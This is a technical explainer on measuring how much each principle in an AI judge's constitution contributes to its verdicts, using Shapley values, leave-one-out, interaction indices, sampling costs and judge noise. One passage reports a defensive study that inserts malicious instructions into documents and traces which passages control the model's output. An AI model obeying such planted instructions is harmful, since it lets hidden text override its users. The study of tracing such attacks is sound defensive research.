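Shapley values calculated from stored answers explain the aggregation rule's verdict, so a different rule can give different values for the same answers. Suppose the checklist in the worked example allows one No. R1 and R4 now pass, because each fails only one check. By symmetry, the failed checks on R2 and R3 still share the credit equally, so A's credit falls from 1.5 to 0.5, B's stays at 0.83, and D's blame disappears. A drops from the most valuable check to the second most valuable. When Asgari and colleagues applied this more lenient rule to the stored answers for the model-written draft, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

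The values don't measure how a single-verdict judge weighs the same text. Asgari and colleagues tested ten faithfulness checks on 80 faithful responses. When a response had to pass every check on a checklist, 41.2% passed. When the judge read the same checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% passed. The checklist therefore wrongly failed about 47 responses, while the single-verdict judge wrongly failed only about 20. At least 27 of the failures that the formula divides among the checks didn't occur when the judge weighed the checks itself. Asgari and colleagues attribute this to a judge reading the paragraph not failing an otherwise faithful response over one borderline inference. On the security reports, the two formats gave nearly the same pass rates, so the size of the gap depends on the task.

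The two kinds of judge also start from different baselines. An all-must-pass checklist with no checks passes every response, so the checks get all the credit for the unfaithful responses it catches. On the same dataset, the single-verdict judge caught 88.1% of the unfaithful responses with no checks and 95.0% with ten. A Shapley calculation for that judge would start from 88.1% and divide only the 6.9-point gain among the checks.

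The invented constitution shows how far apart the scores can be. Suppose again that the judge prefers the cautious response on the same 70 pairs under H alone and under S alone, and on 30 pairs under C alone. If the majority decides each pair and a tie counts as half a cautious choice, the payoff is 50 with no principles and 70 with all three.

| Principle | Leave-one-out, majority vote | Shapley, majority vote | Leave-one-out, single-verdict judge | Shapley, single-verdict judge |
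|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | +20 | +16.67 | +4 | +16.67 |
| S | +20 | +16.67 | +4 | +16.67 |
| C | 0 | −13.33 | −8 | −9.33 |

The Shapley values for H and S match only by coincidence. Their leave-one-out effects are five times as large under the majority vote as under the single-verdict judge, so a drafter who relied on the majority vote would greatly overestimate the effect of deleting either principle from the single-verdict judge's prompt.

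No one has measured this gap for a real constitution, but *MaxShapley* provides a comparison from another field. It divides credit for a search engine's answer among the sources the engine used, also without rerunning the model on every subset. A language model breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each one. Each key point's payoff is the best score among the available sources, and the total is a weighted sum over the key points.

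This payoff also has an exact solution. Suppose three sources support a key point with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three cover the first 0.2, so each gets a third of it. The two stronger sources split the next 0.3, and the strongest gets the last 0.3 alone. Their values are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.52, which add up to 0.8. For each key point, the calculation sorts the scores and goes through them once. If every score is 0 or 1, the sources that score 1 share the credit equally, which is Asgari and colleagues' formula. Graded scores could be useful for a judge that rates how badly a response breaks each principle, if the aggregation rule uses the worst rating.

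The researchers compared these values with Shapley values computed by having the model write a new answer from every subset of six sources and having a judge score each answer as a whole. The two rankings of the sources correlated strongly on two datasets but only moderately on the third. Some of the disagreement comes from the whole-answer scores, which were unstable. In one example, two answers with the same meaning averaged 0.3 and 1.0. The first set of values was exact for its own payoff and used less than 6% of the tokens needed for the second.

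## Redundant and interacting principles

Leave-one-out can make two important clauses look useless when either one can substitute for the other. In the invented constitution, deleting H (avoid harm) or S (put safety first) alone lowers the score by only 4 points, but deleting both lowers it by 34. A drafter who added the two individual drops would expect a loss of only 8 points.

The Shapley value gives both clauses substantial credit, but the amount depends on how many clauses express the same idea. In a constitution with only H and C (answer directly), H adds 30 points whether it comes before or after C, so its Shapley value is 30. Adding S lowers H's value to 16.67, even though H's wording, the judge and the response pairs stay the same.

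Adding more paraphrases of a principle lowers each one's score further. Suppose a constitution states H's idea in k clauses, any one of which is enough to add the full 30 points. The clauses share the credit equally, so each gets 30/k, which is 15 points with two clauses and 7.5 with four. If C always subtracts 10 points, its effect is a third the size of H's when one clause states H's idea, but larger than the effect of any single clause when four clauses state it. The judge's labels are the same in both cases. Anyone comparing scores therefore needs to know how the researcher split the text into principles, especially if the constitution is a long explanatory document.

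*Redundancy-aware unsupervised ranking based on game theory* (2022) points out that redundant players also get similar Shapley values, so they rank close together. A drafter who kept only the top five principles might keep five versions of the same idea. The paper's method, designed for ranking sets of genes, penalises a set that overlaps with those already ranked.

### The interaction index

Two principles interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For principles i and j, and a subset T of the other principles, the difference is

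Δ(T) = v(T, i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

This difference can change with T, so the pairwise Shapley interaction index averages it over all the subsets. With the weights given in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), the index is

I(i, j) = sum over all T of [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ(T)

As in the Shapley value, every subset size has the same total weight. With three principles, the third is either absent or present, and each case gets half the weight.

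| Pair | Δ without the third principle | Δ with the third principle | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and S | 72 − 70 − 70 + 40 = −28 | 64 − 60 − 60 + 30 = −26 | −27 |
| H and C | 60 − 70 − 30 + 40 = 0 | 64 − 72 − 60 + 70 = +2 | +1 |
| S and C | 60 − 70 − 30 + 40 = 0 | 64 − 72 − 60 + 70 = +2 | +1 |

*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) traces the index to Murofushi and Soneda (1993) and interprets negative values as redundancy and positive values as complementarity. H and S together add about 27 points less than the sum of their separate effects. H and C have opposite effects on the judge's caution, but they barely interact because their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects.

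Merging the two principles, as in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022), also gives the same number. If H and S always enter the prompt together, their Shapley value as a single principle is 33. The Shapley value of H in a constitution without S is 30, as is that of S in one without H. Subtracting these two values from the merged one gives an interaction of 33 − 30 − 30 = −27.

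### Exceptions and priorities

Some principles have no effect unless another principle is present. Suppose principle D is to prefer the more detailed response, and principle E makes an exception to D when the user asks for a short answer. In a hypothetical set of 100 response pairs, a human annotator preferred the shorter response in the 20 pairs where the user asked for a short answer, and the more detailed response in the other 80.

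| Principles in the prompt | % of pairs where the judge agrees with the annotator | % of pairs where the judge picks the more detailed response |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 80 |
| E | 60 | 50 |
| D and E | 80 | 70 |

Adding D makes the judge agree with the annotator on 20 more of the ordinary pairs but disagree on 10 of the pairs where the user wanted brevity. Adding E as well restores agreement on those 10. With agreement as the payoff, E has an isolation effect of 0, a leave-one-out effect of +10 and a Shapley value of +5. The interaction is 80 − 70 − 60 + 60 = +10, because the two clauses reinforce each other.

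With the share of detailed responses as the payoff, the interaction between D and E is 70 − 80 − 50 + 50 = −10. The two principles don't overlap, and the index is negative because E undoes part of D's effect. A negative index is therefore good evidence of redundancy only when each principle alone also shifts the payoff in the same direction, as H and S do.

A priority clause may have an effect only when two other principles are present. Let P be a clause that puts avoiding harm before answering directly when the two conflict. In a constitution of H, C and P, suppose P raises the payoff from 60 to 68 when both H and C are present and otherwise changes nothing. Its isolation effect is 0, its leave-one-out effect is +8, and its Shapley value is +2.67. The pairwise index is +4 for all three pairs, including H and C, which don't interact at all without P. Because the index divides the three-way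 effect evenly among the pairs, readers can't tell from these values that the effect requires all three clauses.

Researchers can extend the index to groups of three, but its sign then becomes hard to interpret. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) gives an example in which the sign alternates as more members of the group are needed to produce the result. The same happens with three clauses that together add 30 points. The three-way index is +30 if any one clause is enough, as with three paraphrases, −60 if it takes two, and +30 again if the clauses work only together.

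### Joint removal, grouped scores and published interactions

The simplest remedy is to delete principles in pairs as well as singly. Deleting both H and S has an effect 26 points larger than the sum of the two single deletions, which shows that they overlap. Testing every pair takes 190 extra passes over the data for 20 principles and 1,653 for 58, so a researcher may want to test only pairs with related wording. Deleting pairs fails when three principles are equivalent, because the remaining one still affects the labels in the same way.

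Another remedy is to score related principles as a group, adding or removing them together. If H and S form a group, the group adds 32 points when it comes first and 34 when it comes after C, so its Shapley value is 33. C gets −9, and the two values still add up to 24. The group's score doesn't depend on how many equivalent clauses express the idea. Grouping also saves computation, because 58 principles sorted into six groups give only 64 subsets of groups.

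However, the result depends on the choice of groups. If the researcher groups H with C instead, that group gets 7 points and S gets 17. S then seems more than twice as important as a group that contains its near-duplicate, because H and C partly cancel out. A group's score can also hide a clause that contributes nothing. Researchers should choose the groups before they see any scores and report the results for each reasonable grouping.

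Researchers can also publish the interactions beside the single scores, so that a drafter who sees 16.67 for H also sees −27 for H and S. Twenty principles have 190 pairwise interactions, though algorithms that search for the largest ones can reduce the work. An interaction index of zero means only that two principles don't interact on average. They could still reinforce each other when a third principle is present and overlap when it is absent.

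The interaction indices also can't be added to the Shapley values. The Shapley values in the example sum to 24, but adding the three interaction indices to them brings the total to −1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this a critical caveat and describes alternatives that avoid it. One is the Shapley-Taylor index. When limited to pairs, it gives H, S and C their isolation effects of 30, 30 and −10. It gives the interaction of H and S −27.33 and each of the other pairs 0.67, so the six values sum to 24. This is probably the easiest version for a drafter to read, since it starts from what each principle does alone and then subtracts the overlap.

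### Reducing 58 principles to 15

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues looked for redundancy in real principles. They had Llama-3-8B, a small model, choose between two responses under one principle at a time. They used 185 principles and 1,800 conversations, which made 333,000 choices, and then applied methods that psychologists use to shorten questionnaires:

1. Make a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each principle. Enter 1 if the judge's choice under that principle matches the human's choice, and 0 if it doesn't.
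2. Remove redundant principles with Unique Variable Analysis, which finds questionnaire items that measure nearly the same thing. The cut-off was 0.25.
3. Draw a graph that links principles with correlated columns, and use Exploratory Graph Analysis to divide it into clusters.
4. Keep the principles that reliably fall into the same cluster (a stability above 0.9) and are well enough connected to the rest of the graph (a loading above 0.25).

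The method doesn't require human preferences. The entries can instead record whether the judge chose the first response under each principle, which is enough to show whether two principles lead to the same choice.

For a safety test, the researchers used 300 conversations to apply the method to the 58 principles of Anthropic's constitution, and kept 15 of them. They then trained two models from the same baseline, one with all 58 principles and one with the 15, using 11,230 conversations for each.

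| Test | Baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Training with about a quarter of the principles gave similar or better results, so much of the full list may have been unnecessary for these tests. But Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train a model on 15 randomly chosen principles, so we can't tell whether their selection method helped or whether almost any 15 would have done as well.

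The short list still contains near-duplicates. Four of its 15 principles ask for the response least likely to offend people from other cultures. One mentions a non-Western audience, and the others mention non-Western traditions, people with a non-Western education or background, and people from cultures that are less industrialised, rich or capitalist. If the researchers were equally likely to draw any principle for each comparison, these four applied to about 7% of comparisons under the full list and 27% under the short one. Shortening the list may therefore have almost quadrupled the weight of this repeated idea, even though it was meant to reduce redundancy.

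Principles can also look related because the judge ignores them. On 50 questions written to test particular principles, the judge chose the intended response 90.0% of the time when given the right principle and 77.1% of the time when given one written for a different question. The researchers attribute the 77.1% to many principles also applying to the other questions, but the judge's own preference for the better response would also produce this result. If the judge relies on that preference under two unrelated principles, its choices under one will be correlated with its choices under the other.

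Principles in the same cluster don't always have similar meanings. One cluster contains both a principle favouring the least censored response and one against potentially harmful rhetoric. This may be because the graph links principles with strong negative correlations as well as strong positive ones. A researcher who treated such a cluster as one group when computing Shapley values could find that its members' effects cancelled out.

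Averaged across principles, the same choices matched human preferences 57.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The three highest principles, which the researchers named "Close Caregiving", "Holistic Care" and "Prioritize Loved Ones", scored between 62.2% and 62.5%. The lowest scores were 51.1% for discouraging a relationship with the user and 51.3% each for caution about medical advice and for avoiding financial advice. The judge had to answer A or B even when a principle was irrelevant, so the low scores for medical and financial advice may only mean that few comparisons involved those topics.

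Wording made a modest difference. The odds of matching the human choice were 27% higher with principles that said what a response should do than with those that said what it should avoid, a difference of roughly six percentage points at these levels. On conversations about helpfulness, the generic instruction to choose the better answer scored 68.5%. These scores are for principles used alone, so they don't show whether a principle would add anything to a constitution that already contained the others.

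### Near-duplicates and accuracy

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford and colleagues also selected principles by individual score alone (correct votes minus incorrect votes). They compared the results with those of their usual greedy selection, which adds principles one at a time to improve the majority vote and so favours principles that correct one another's mistakes.

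Selecting principles by their individual scores often produced near-duplicates, because a principle very similar to a high-scoring one usually scores well too. In one published list of refined principles, five of the first ten call for concrete examples or specific details, each with slightly different exceptions. Greedy selection gave more varied lists, but accuracy on new pairs was almost the same.

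| Principles and selection method | Majority vote, training pairs | Majority vote, test pairs | Single-verdict judge, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, individual scores | 66.8% | 62.7% | 64.1% |
| Original, greedy | 70.5% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| Refined, individual scores | 69.4% | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| Refined, greedy | 70.8% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

These averages differ slightly from the paper's main results, which give 60.7% for the majority vote with original principles and greedy selection. The paper doesn't explain why. In any case, the differences between the methods on test pairs are smaller than the uncertainty of about two points on each average.

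The near-duplicate principles gave some ideas several votes, but this may have done little damage to the majority vote because the repeated ideas were mostly accuracy and useful detail, which people often prefer anyway. A developer who checks only label accuracy could easily miss that half the principles repeat the same idea. A drafter who then scored those principles one at a time would underestimate the effect of the idea they share.

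### Correcting for correlated criteria

When a judge answers each criterion separately, a developer can reduce the weight of criteria that tend to agree. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that writes new criteria for each user request. The judge decides whether each response meets each criterion, and the response with the higher weighted total wins.

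1. The model reads the request and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. Filters remove new criteria that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's, contradict an existing criterion or substantially overlap with one. The overlap filter is a language model, told to reject a criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning.
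4. The process stops after 15 rejections.
5. A formula gives lower weights to criteria whose scores are highly correlated. It needs no human labels.

Shen and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the judge's error rate, which shows how redundancy limits the benefit of adding criteria. In the simplest case, where m criteria are equally useful and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, they lower the bound as much as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria would. If the correlation is 0.5, seven criteria are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to only about 1.9.

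The researchers tested the method on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on PPE, a collection of human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy with no criteria | Refined criteria, equal weights | Refined criteria, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 71.2% | 73.7% |
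| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Most of GPT-4o's gain came from the refined criteria. The last two columns differ only in the weights, so adjusting for correlation added between 2.5 and 3.7 points. The JudgeBench gains are less certain because that test had only 350 pairs, so 3.3 points is about 12 pairs. PPE has about 10,200 pairs, so its gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

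Adjusting the weights also seems to reduce the harm from overlong lists of principles. When the process continued until 20 rejections instead of 15, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with adjusted weights. Some of the equal-weight drop may be noise, since those results also varied by a few points at lower thresholds.

The formula only partly corrects for duplication. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, a third is unrelated to either, and all three have the same variance, the formula gives the correlated ones a weight of about 0.73 each and the third a weight of 1. The shared idea therefore still counts almost one and a half times as much as the unrelated one, compared with twice as much under equal weights. A single-verdict judge has no such weights, so its developer would have to change the text instead.

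Shen and colleagues did not report a test without the overlap filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown, and one of their examples suggests that it misses paraphrases. In that example, a user asked for the shortest possible email selling a service that makes websites faster. The seven initial criteria grew to thirty, including two that reward saying that a faster site improves search rankings and two that reward tailoring the message to the recipient's type of business.

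## The cost of sampling, and the noise in the judge

Computing Shapley values and interaction indices requires payoffs for many subsets of the principles, and the judge has to label the whole dataset again for each payoff. In an example with 15 principles and 500 response pairs, one subset takes 1,000 calls because the judge sees each pair in both orders.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford and colleagues report paying an average of $0.68 per million input tokens and $3.27 per million output tokens across six models. They estimated that a typical call used 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, which costs about $0.00067.

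| Method | Subsets for each pair | Judge calls | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 16,000 | $11 |
| One random order for each pair | 16 | 16,000 | $11 |
| 200 random orders, shared by all pairs | 2,802 | 2.8 million | $1,870 |
| Every subset | 32,768 | 32.8 million | $21,900 |

Each shared order adds 14 partial lists to the empty and full lists, which all orders share. Some partial lists recur, since there are only 15 ways to include a single principle. Storing and reusing the answers would reduce the number of subsets needed from 2,802 to roughly 2,080. For comparison, all the experiments in Clifford and colleagues' paper took about 350,000 calls and cost about $250.

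A long constitution costs more. Most of the calls behind those averages collected votes on principles, and only a minority were for a verdict under a whole constitution. If the 15 principles add 10,000 tokens to the 500-token prompt, leave-one-out costs about $113 and the 200 shared orders cost about $11,400. Leave-one-out becomes more than ten times as expensive, but the shared orders become only six times as expensive because their partial lists average half the length of the full one. A judge that reasons at length before answering also costs more. With the short prompt, 1,000 tokens of output would make each call more than five times as expensive.

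### One random order for each pair

A researcher who wants Shapley values only for the whole dataset can get them for the price of leave-one-out:

1. For each response pair, shuffle the 15 principles separately.
2. Have the judge label the pair with no principles, then again after adding each principle in the shuffled order. This takes 16 prompts, or 32 calls with both response orders.
3. Credit each principle with the change in that pair's payoff when it was added. The change is +1 if the judge switches to the more cautious response, −1 if it switches away, and 0 if it does neither.
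4. Average each principle's credits over the 500 pairs.

A principle's Shapley value for one pair is its average credit over all possible orders, so the credit from one random order equals that value on average. By the additivity axiom, the principle's Shapley value for the dataset is the average of its values for the pairs, so the average of the 500 credits is an unbiased estimate of the dataset value. This mathematical result holds for any payoff that is an average over pairs.

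The credit for a single pair is unreliable when it comes from one order. Suppose H or S alone is enough to change the judge's choice on a pair, and C has no effect. H and S each have a Shapley value of 1/2 for that pair, but a single order gives 1 to whichever comes first and 0 to the other. Over 500 such pairs, H and S would each come first about 250 times, and their average credits would be close to 1/2. A researcher who needs to know which pairs a principle affects has to run many orders on each pair.

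The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, depends on how often the label changes. Let f be the share of pairs that change when the principle is added, d the net effect and m the number of pairs, with f and d as fractions. Then

standard error = √[(f − d²) / m]

If adding the principle flips 8% of 500 labels for a net effect of 4 points, the standard error of that effect is 1.25 points. If it flips 20% for the same net effect, the standard error is 2.0 points. Adding principles in random order will often flip more labels than deleting each one from the full list, because a principle added early has fewer others to overlap with.

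Using the same 200 orders for every pair takes 175 times as many calls as using one order per pair, and it improves the precision of the average surprisingly little. In the invented example, H gets 30, 30, 2, 4, 30 and 4 points under the six possible orders, a standard deviation of about 13. With 200 random orders, the choice of orders alone leaves a standard error of about 0.9 points. With one order per pair and 500 pairs, the standard error for H would be about 1.7 points if all its flips went in the same direction. Using the 2.8 million calls to test one order on each of 87,500 pairs would reduce it to about 0.13 points.

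### Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and regression

Running random orders is called permutation sampling. In its usual form, the researcher applies each shuffled order to the whole dataset, credits each principle with the change in payoff it produces, and averages the credits over many shuffles. Like the Shapley formula, the method assumes that the payoff depends only on which principles are present. It makes no assumption about how principles interact, and its estimates add up to the constitution's total effect if the researcher stores one payoff for each subset and reuses it.

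KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses regression and doesn't need complete orders:

1. Measure the payoff with no principles and with all of them.
2. Draw other subsets at random and measure their payoffs.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the payoff from which principles are present. Give each subset the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where s is the number of principles in it.
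4. Fix the model's prediction for the empty list at the measured payoff, and make the coefficients add up to the difference between the full and empty lists. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The weights are much larger for very short and very long lists. With 15 principles, a list of one gets about 1,700 times the weight of a list of seven. With three principles, all six partial lists get the same weight, and the fit to the invented table gives exactly 16.67, 16.67 and −9.33. A linear model fitted to every possible list gives the exact Shapley values even when the principles interact. If only a sample of lists is used, interactions make the estimates less precise. Like permutation sampling, KernelSHAP assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on the order of the list.

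The regression framework of Lauziere and colleagues is designed to test which parts of a prompt matter:

1. Divide the prompt into parts that can be present or absent, and code each part as 1 or 0.
2. Run the prompts and score the outputs.
3. Start with a model that contains only the baseline score, and add a part if its p-value passes a threshold corrected for the number of tests.
4. Consider an interaction only if the model already includes the simpler terms within it, and apply a stricter threshold to larger interactions.

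The framework also allows a penalty that shrinks small coefficients towards zero. For continuous scores, it assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. For yes-or-no outcomes, it uses logistic regression.

In their arithmetic experiment, the separate effects of the prompt's parts explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B's scores and 77% in GPT-OSS-20B's. The researchers ran every version of the prompt and used a probability as the score, which involves no random choice of words. Most of the remaining 28% and 23% must therefore come from interactions between the parts. This makes the error assumption hard to defend, because it treats systematic effects as random scatter. In a study of preference labels, labels for the same pair under different subsets of principles are also related, so standard errors should be clustered by pair.

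A researcher can also run a random sample of the versions. *TracLLM* describes two such methods, LIME and ContextCite, which randomly include or omit each passage of an input and fit a linear model with a penalty on small coefficients. If each principle has an even chance of inclusion and the fit has no penalty, the coefficients estimate Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values.

### Searching for large effects

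Other methods save calls by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, designed one for inputs with up to about a thousand parts:

1. Choose subsets according to an error-correcting code, the kind of code that engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels.
2. Run the model on each subset.
3. Decode the results to find which groups of parts matter and how much.
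4. Use this short list of effects to predict the output for any other subset and to calculate scores.

SPEX assumes that most possible interactions are close to zero and that the large ones involve few parts, usually fewer than five. On long inputs, its predictions for random subsets explained up to 20% more of the variation in the outputs than those of methods that give each part a single score.

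With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX needs about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂(n) runs for n principles. For 15 principles, that means running about 15,000 subsets, nearly half of the 32,768 possible. SPEX was not designed for lists this short, and a researcher who can run that many subsets might as well run them all.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold at equal faithfulness. They draw random subsets, train boosted trees to predict the model's output from them, and extract the largest interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough in their tests. Running time fell less, about threefold with a small language model and fivefold with an image-and-text model.

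ProxySPEX assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of parts has a large interaction, smaller groups within it usually have large effects too. On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one part from a large interaction were also among the large ones. A constitution's exceptions and priorities probably fit this pattern. Even if a priority clause adds 8 points only when two other principles are present, the terms that ProxySPEX uses divide this effect equally among the three principles, their three pairs and the group of three.

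Butler and colleagues tested between 2n log₂(n) and 8n log₂(n) subsets for an input with n parts, which for 15 principles would be about 117 to 469 subsets. Labelling all 500 pairs in both orders under each subset would cost roughly $80 to $310. For 58 principles, the method would need about 680 to 2,720 subsets, but it becomes more attractive because running every subset is impossible. Their experiments used inputs with 60 to 512 parts, such as words and sentences, and the models weren't judging responses, so the savings on a constitution are unknown.

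*TracLLM* uses a different shortcut to find the K passages that contribute most to an output:

1. Divide the input into more than K groups of passages.
2. Score each group, for instance by permutation sampling.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half and repeat until each contains one passage.

With e random orders per round, the number of runs the search needs grows in proportion to K × e × log(n), while ordinary permutation sampling grows in proportion to e × n. If we ignore constant factors and set K = 5, the search needs about a fifth as many runs as ordinary sampling for 200 passages, but slightly more for 15 principles.

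The paper measured accuracy at roughly equal compute, so its results don't show how much time the search saves for a given accuracy. In one test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times into each long document and tried to find the passages containing it. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on documents from the MuSiQue dataset.

| Method | Share of selected passages that were malicious | Seconds per document |
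|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192.1 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 68% | 455.9 |
| Regression on 500 random subsets | 72% | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 403.7 |

Testing each passage alone took about 1% of the time of the full search and was just as accurate, because a single copy of the instruction was enough to control the output. Leave-one-out failed because four other copies remained after each deletion.

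TracLLM also averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%, to reduce noise, so its scores aren't ordinary Shapley values. In the invented example, H would score 30, since half of its contributions are 30. The search also discards groups with low scores, so it could lose a principle like C, which has a large negative effect. TracLLM is better suited to finding the strongest positive influences than to auditing a whole constitution.

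### How often a judge changes its own verdict

All these methods compare payoffs, and some of the difference between two payoffs may be random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often judges' verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated at temperature 0.

A pilot used 80 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user requests. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each compared the same two responses to each prompt ten times, and then ten more times with the responses swapped. A change between a preference and a tie counted as a disagreement. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on about 2.9% of comparisons in either order. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 6.2% in one order and 7.6% in the other.

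The full study compared ten models' responses with a fixed reference response, again with ten runs.

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Haiku's rate in the pilot was more than 20 times its Arena-Hard rate in the full study. The drop could be due to the different response pairs or to the structured answer format that the full study required. A researcher therefore can't reuse a noise floor from another study, even one with the same judge, and has to rerun the full constitution on the new study's pairs.

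Ayyagari also didn't disable caching by the company serving the models. If the service sometimes returned a saved answer, the true flip rates are higher than the reported ones, and some of the differences between judges may come from the service. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so other platforms may give different rates.

Gemini changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, which were probably close calls. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

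Votes on separate principles can be even noisier. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a model voted twice on whether a principle applied, and its two votes matched only 87.0% of the time, so estimates of coverage need reruns too.

Rerunning the judge with the full constitution costs about 67 cents for 500 short pairs in both orders. One rerun gives only a rough estimate of the noise floor. If the true flip rate is 3%, the expected number of flipped labels is about 15, but anything from 8 to 22 would be unsurprising. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

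### Flip rates and signed effects

With a noise floor of 3%, deleting a principle that has no influence on the judge will still flip about 15 of 500 labels. These random flips are equally likely in either direction, so the expected net effect is zero, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate, as Weng and colleagues did, is only a rough correction. If every pair had the same chance of a random flip, the exact correction would be

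real change rate = (observed flip rate − noise floor) / (1 − 2 × noise floor)

With 8% observed flips and a 3% noise floor, this gives 5.3%, slightly more than the 5% from simple subtraction. But Ayyagari's results show that the chance isn't the same for every pair, and subtracting the noise floor can hide a real effect. Suppose a principle raises the probability that the judge picks the cautious response from 0.4 to 0.6 on some close pairs. On average, a run with the principle and a run without it will differ on 52% of those pairs, but two runs without it would already differ on 48%. The flip rate rises by only 4 points, while the expected signed effect is 20 points.

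The signed effect is unbiased because the random errors in each condition's payoff average out to zero, so they don't shift the expected difference between two payoffs. This requires the judge to stay the same. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the change could look like a principle's effect. Mixing the calls for different conditions, rather than running one condition after another, reduces this risk.

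Another weakness of leave-one-out is that all 15 estimates use the same run of the full constitution. If that run is 1 point too high by chance, every effect is 1 point too high. Averaging several runs of the full constitution reduces this shared error, and the spread among those runs also gives the noise floor.

### Random payoffs and the Shapley axioms

The Shapley axioms assume that each subset has one fixed payoff. Naudot and colleagues worked out which of the axioms still hold when a model's output is random.

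| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new output at every use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails without stored outputs because the calculation uses most payoffs twice. Suppose the payoff is 40 with no principles and becomes 70, 72 and 64 as we add H, S and C in that order. The payoff with H alone is added in H's credit and subtracted in S's, so it cancels out and the credits sum to 64 − 40 = 24. If we run the judge again for the second use and get 68 instead of 70, H gets 30, S gets 4 and C gets −8, which sum to 26.

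Storing the first result and reusing it restores efficiency and saves calls. With 15 principles, calculating every Shapley value separately would use about 491,500 payoffs, 15 times the number of subsets. But the stored result keeps any random error from the first run, and Naudot and colleagues warn that reuse can make the model look more consistent than it is.

They also say that repeated sampling makes the values more stable but doesn't restore efficiency. This is true if the researcher draws new samples each time a payoff is used. If the researcher instead averages several runs for each subset and reuses that average, the payoffs are fixed again and the credits add up.

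The other two axioms guarantee less than the table suggests, because they apply to the payoffs that the researcher observes. A principle gets exactly zero only if it never changes an observed payoff. With a noisy judge, a principle that has no effect will usually get a small positive or negative score, and two duplicates will get slightly different scores, even if the researcher stores the outputs.

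The sliding window in the table saves calls by calculating Shapley values for a few neighbouring principles at a time while all the others stay in the prompt. With a window of three and 15 principles, it needs only 56 different subsets. But if a principle's near-duplicate is more than two places away in the list, the two never share a window, and the principle gets a low score, as it would under leave-one-out.

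### Intervals for one principle and for fifteen

Suppose deleting a principle flips 8% of 500 labels, 30 in one direction and 10 in the other. The net effect is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of √[(0.08 − 0.04²) / 500], or about 1.25 points. The 95% interval is about two standard errors on either side, from 1.5 to 6.5 points. The observed flips include the random ones, so the interval already allows for noise in the judge. Like McNemar's test, it assumes that the pairs are independent.

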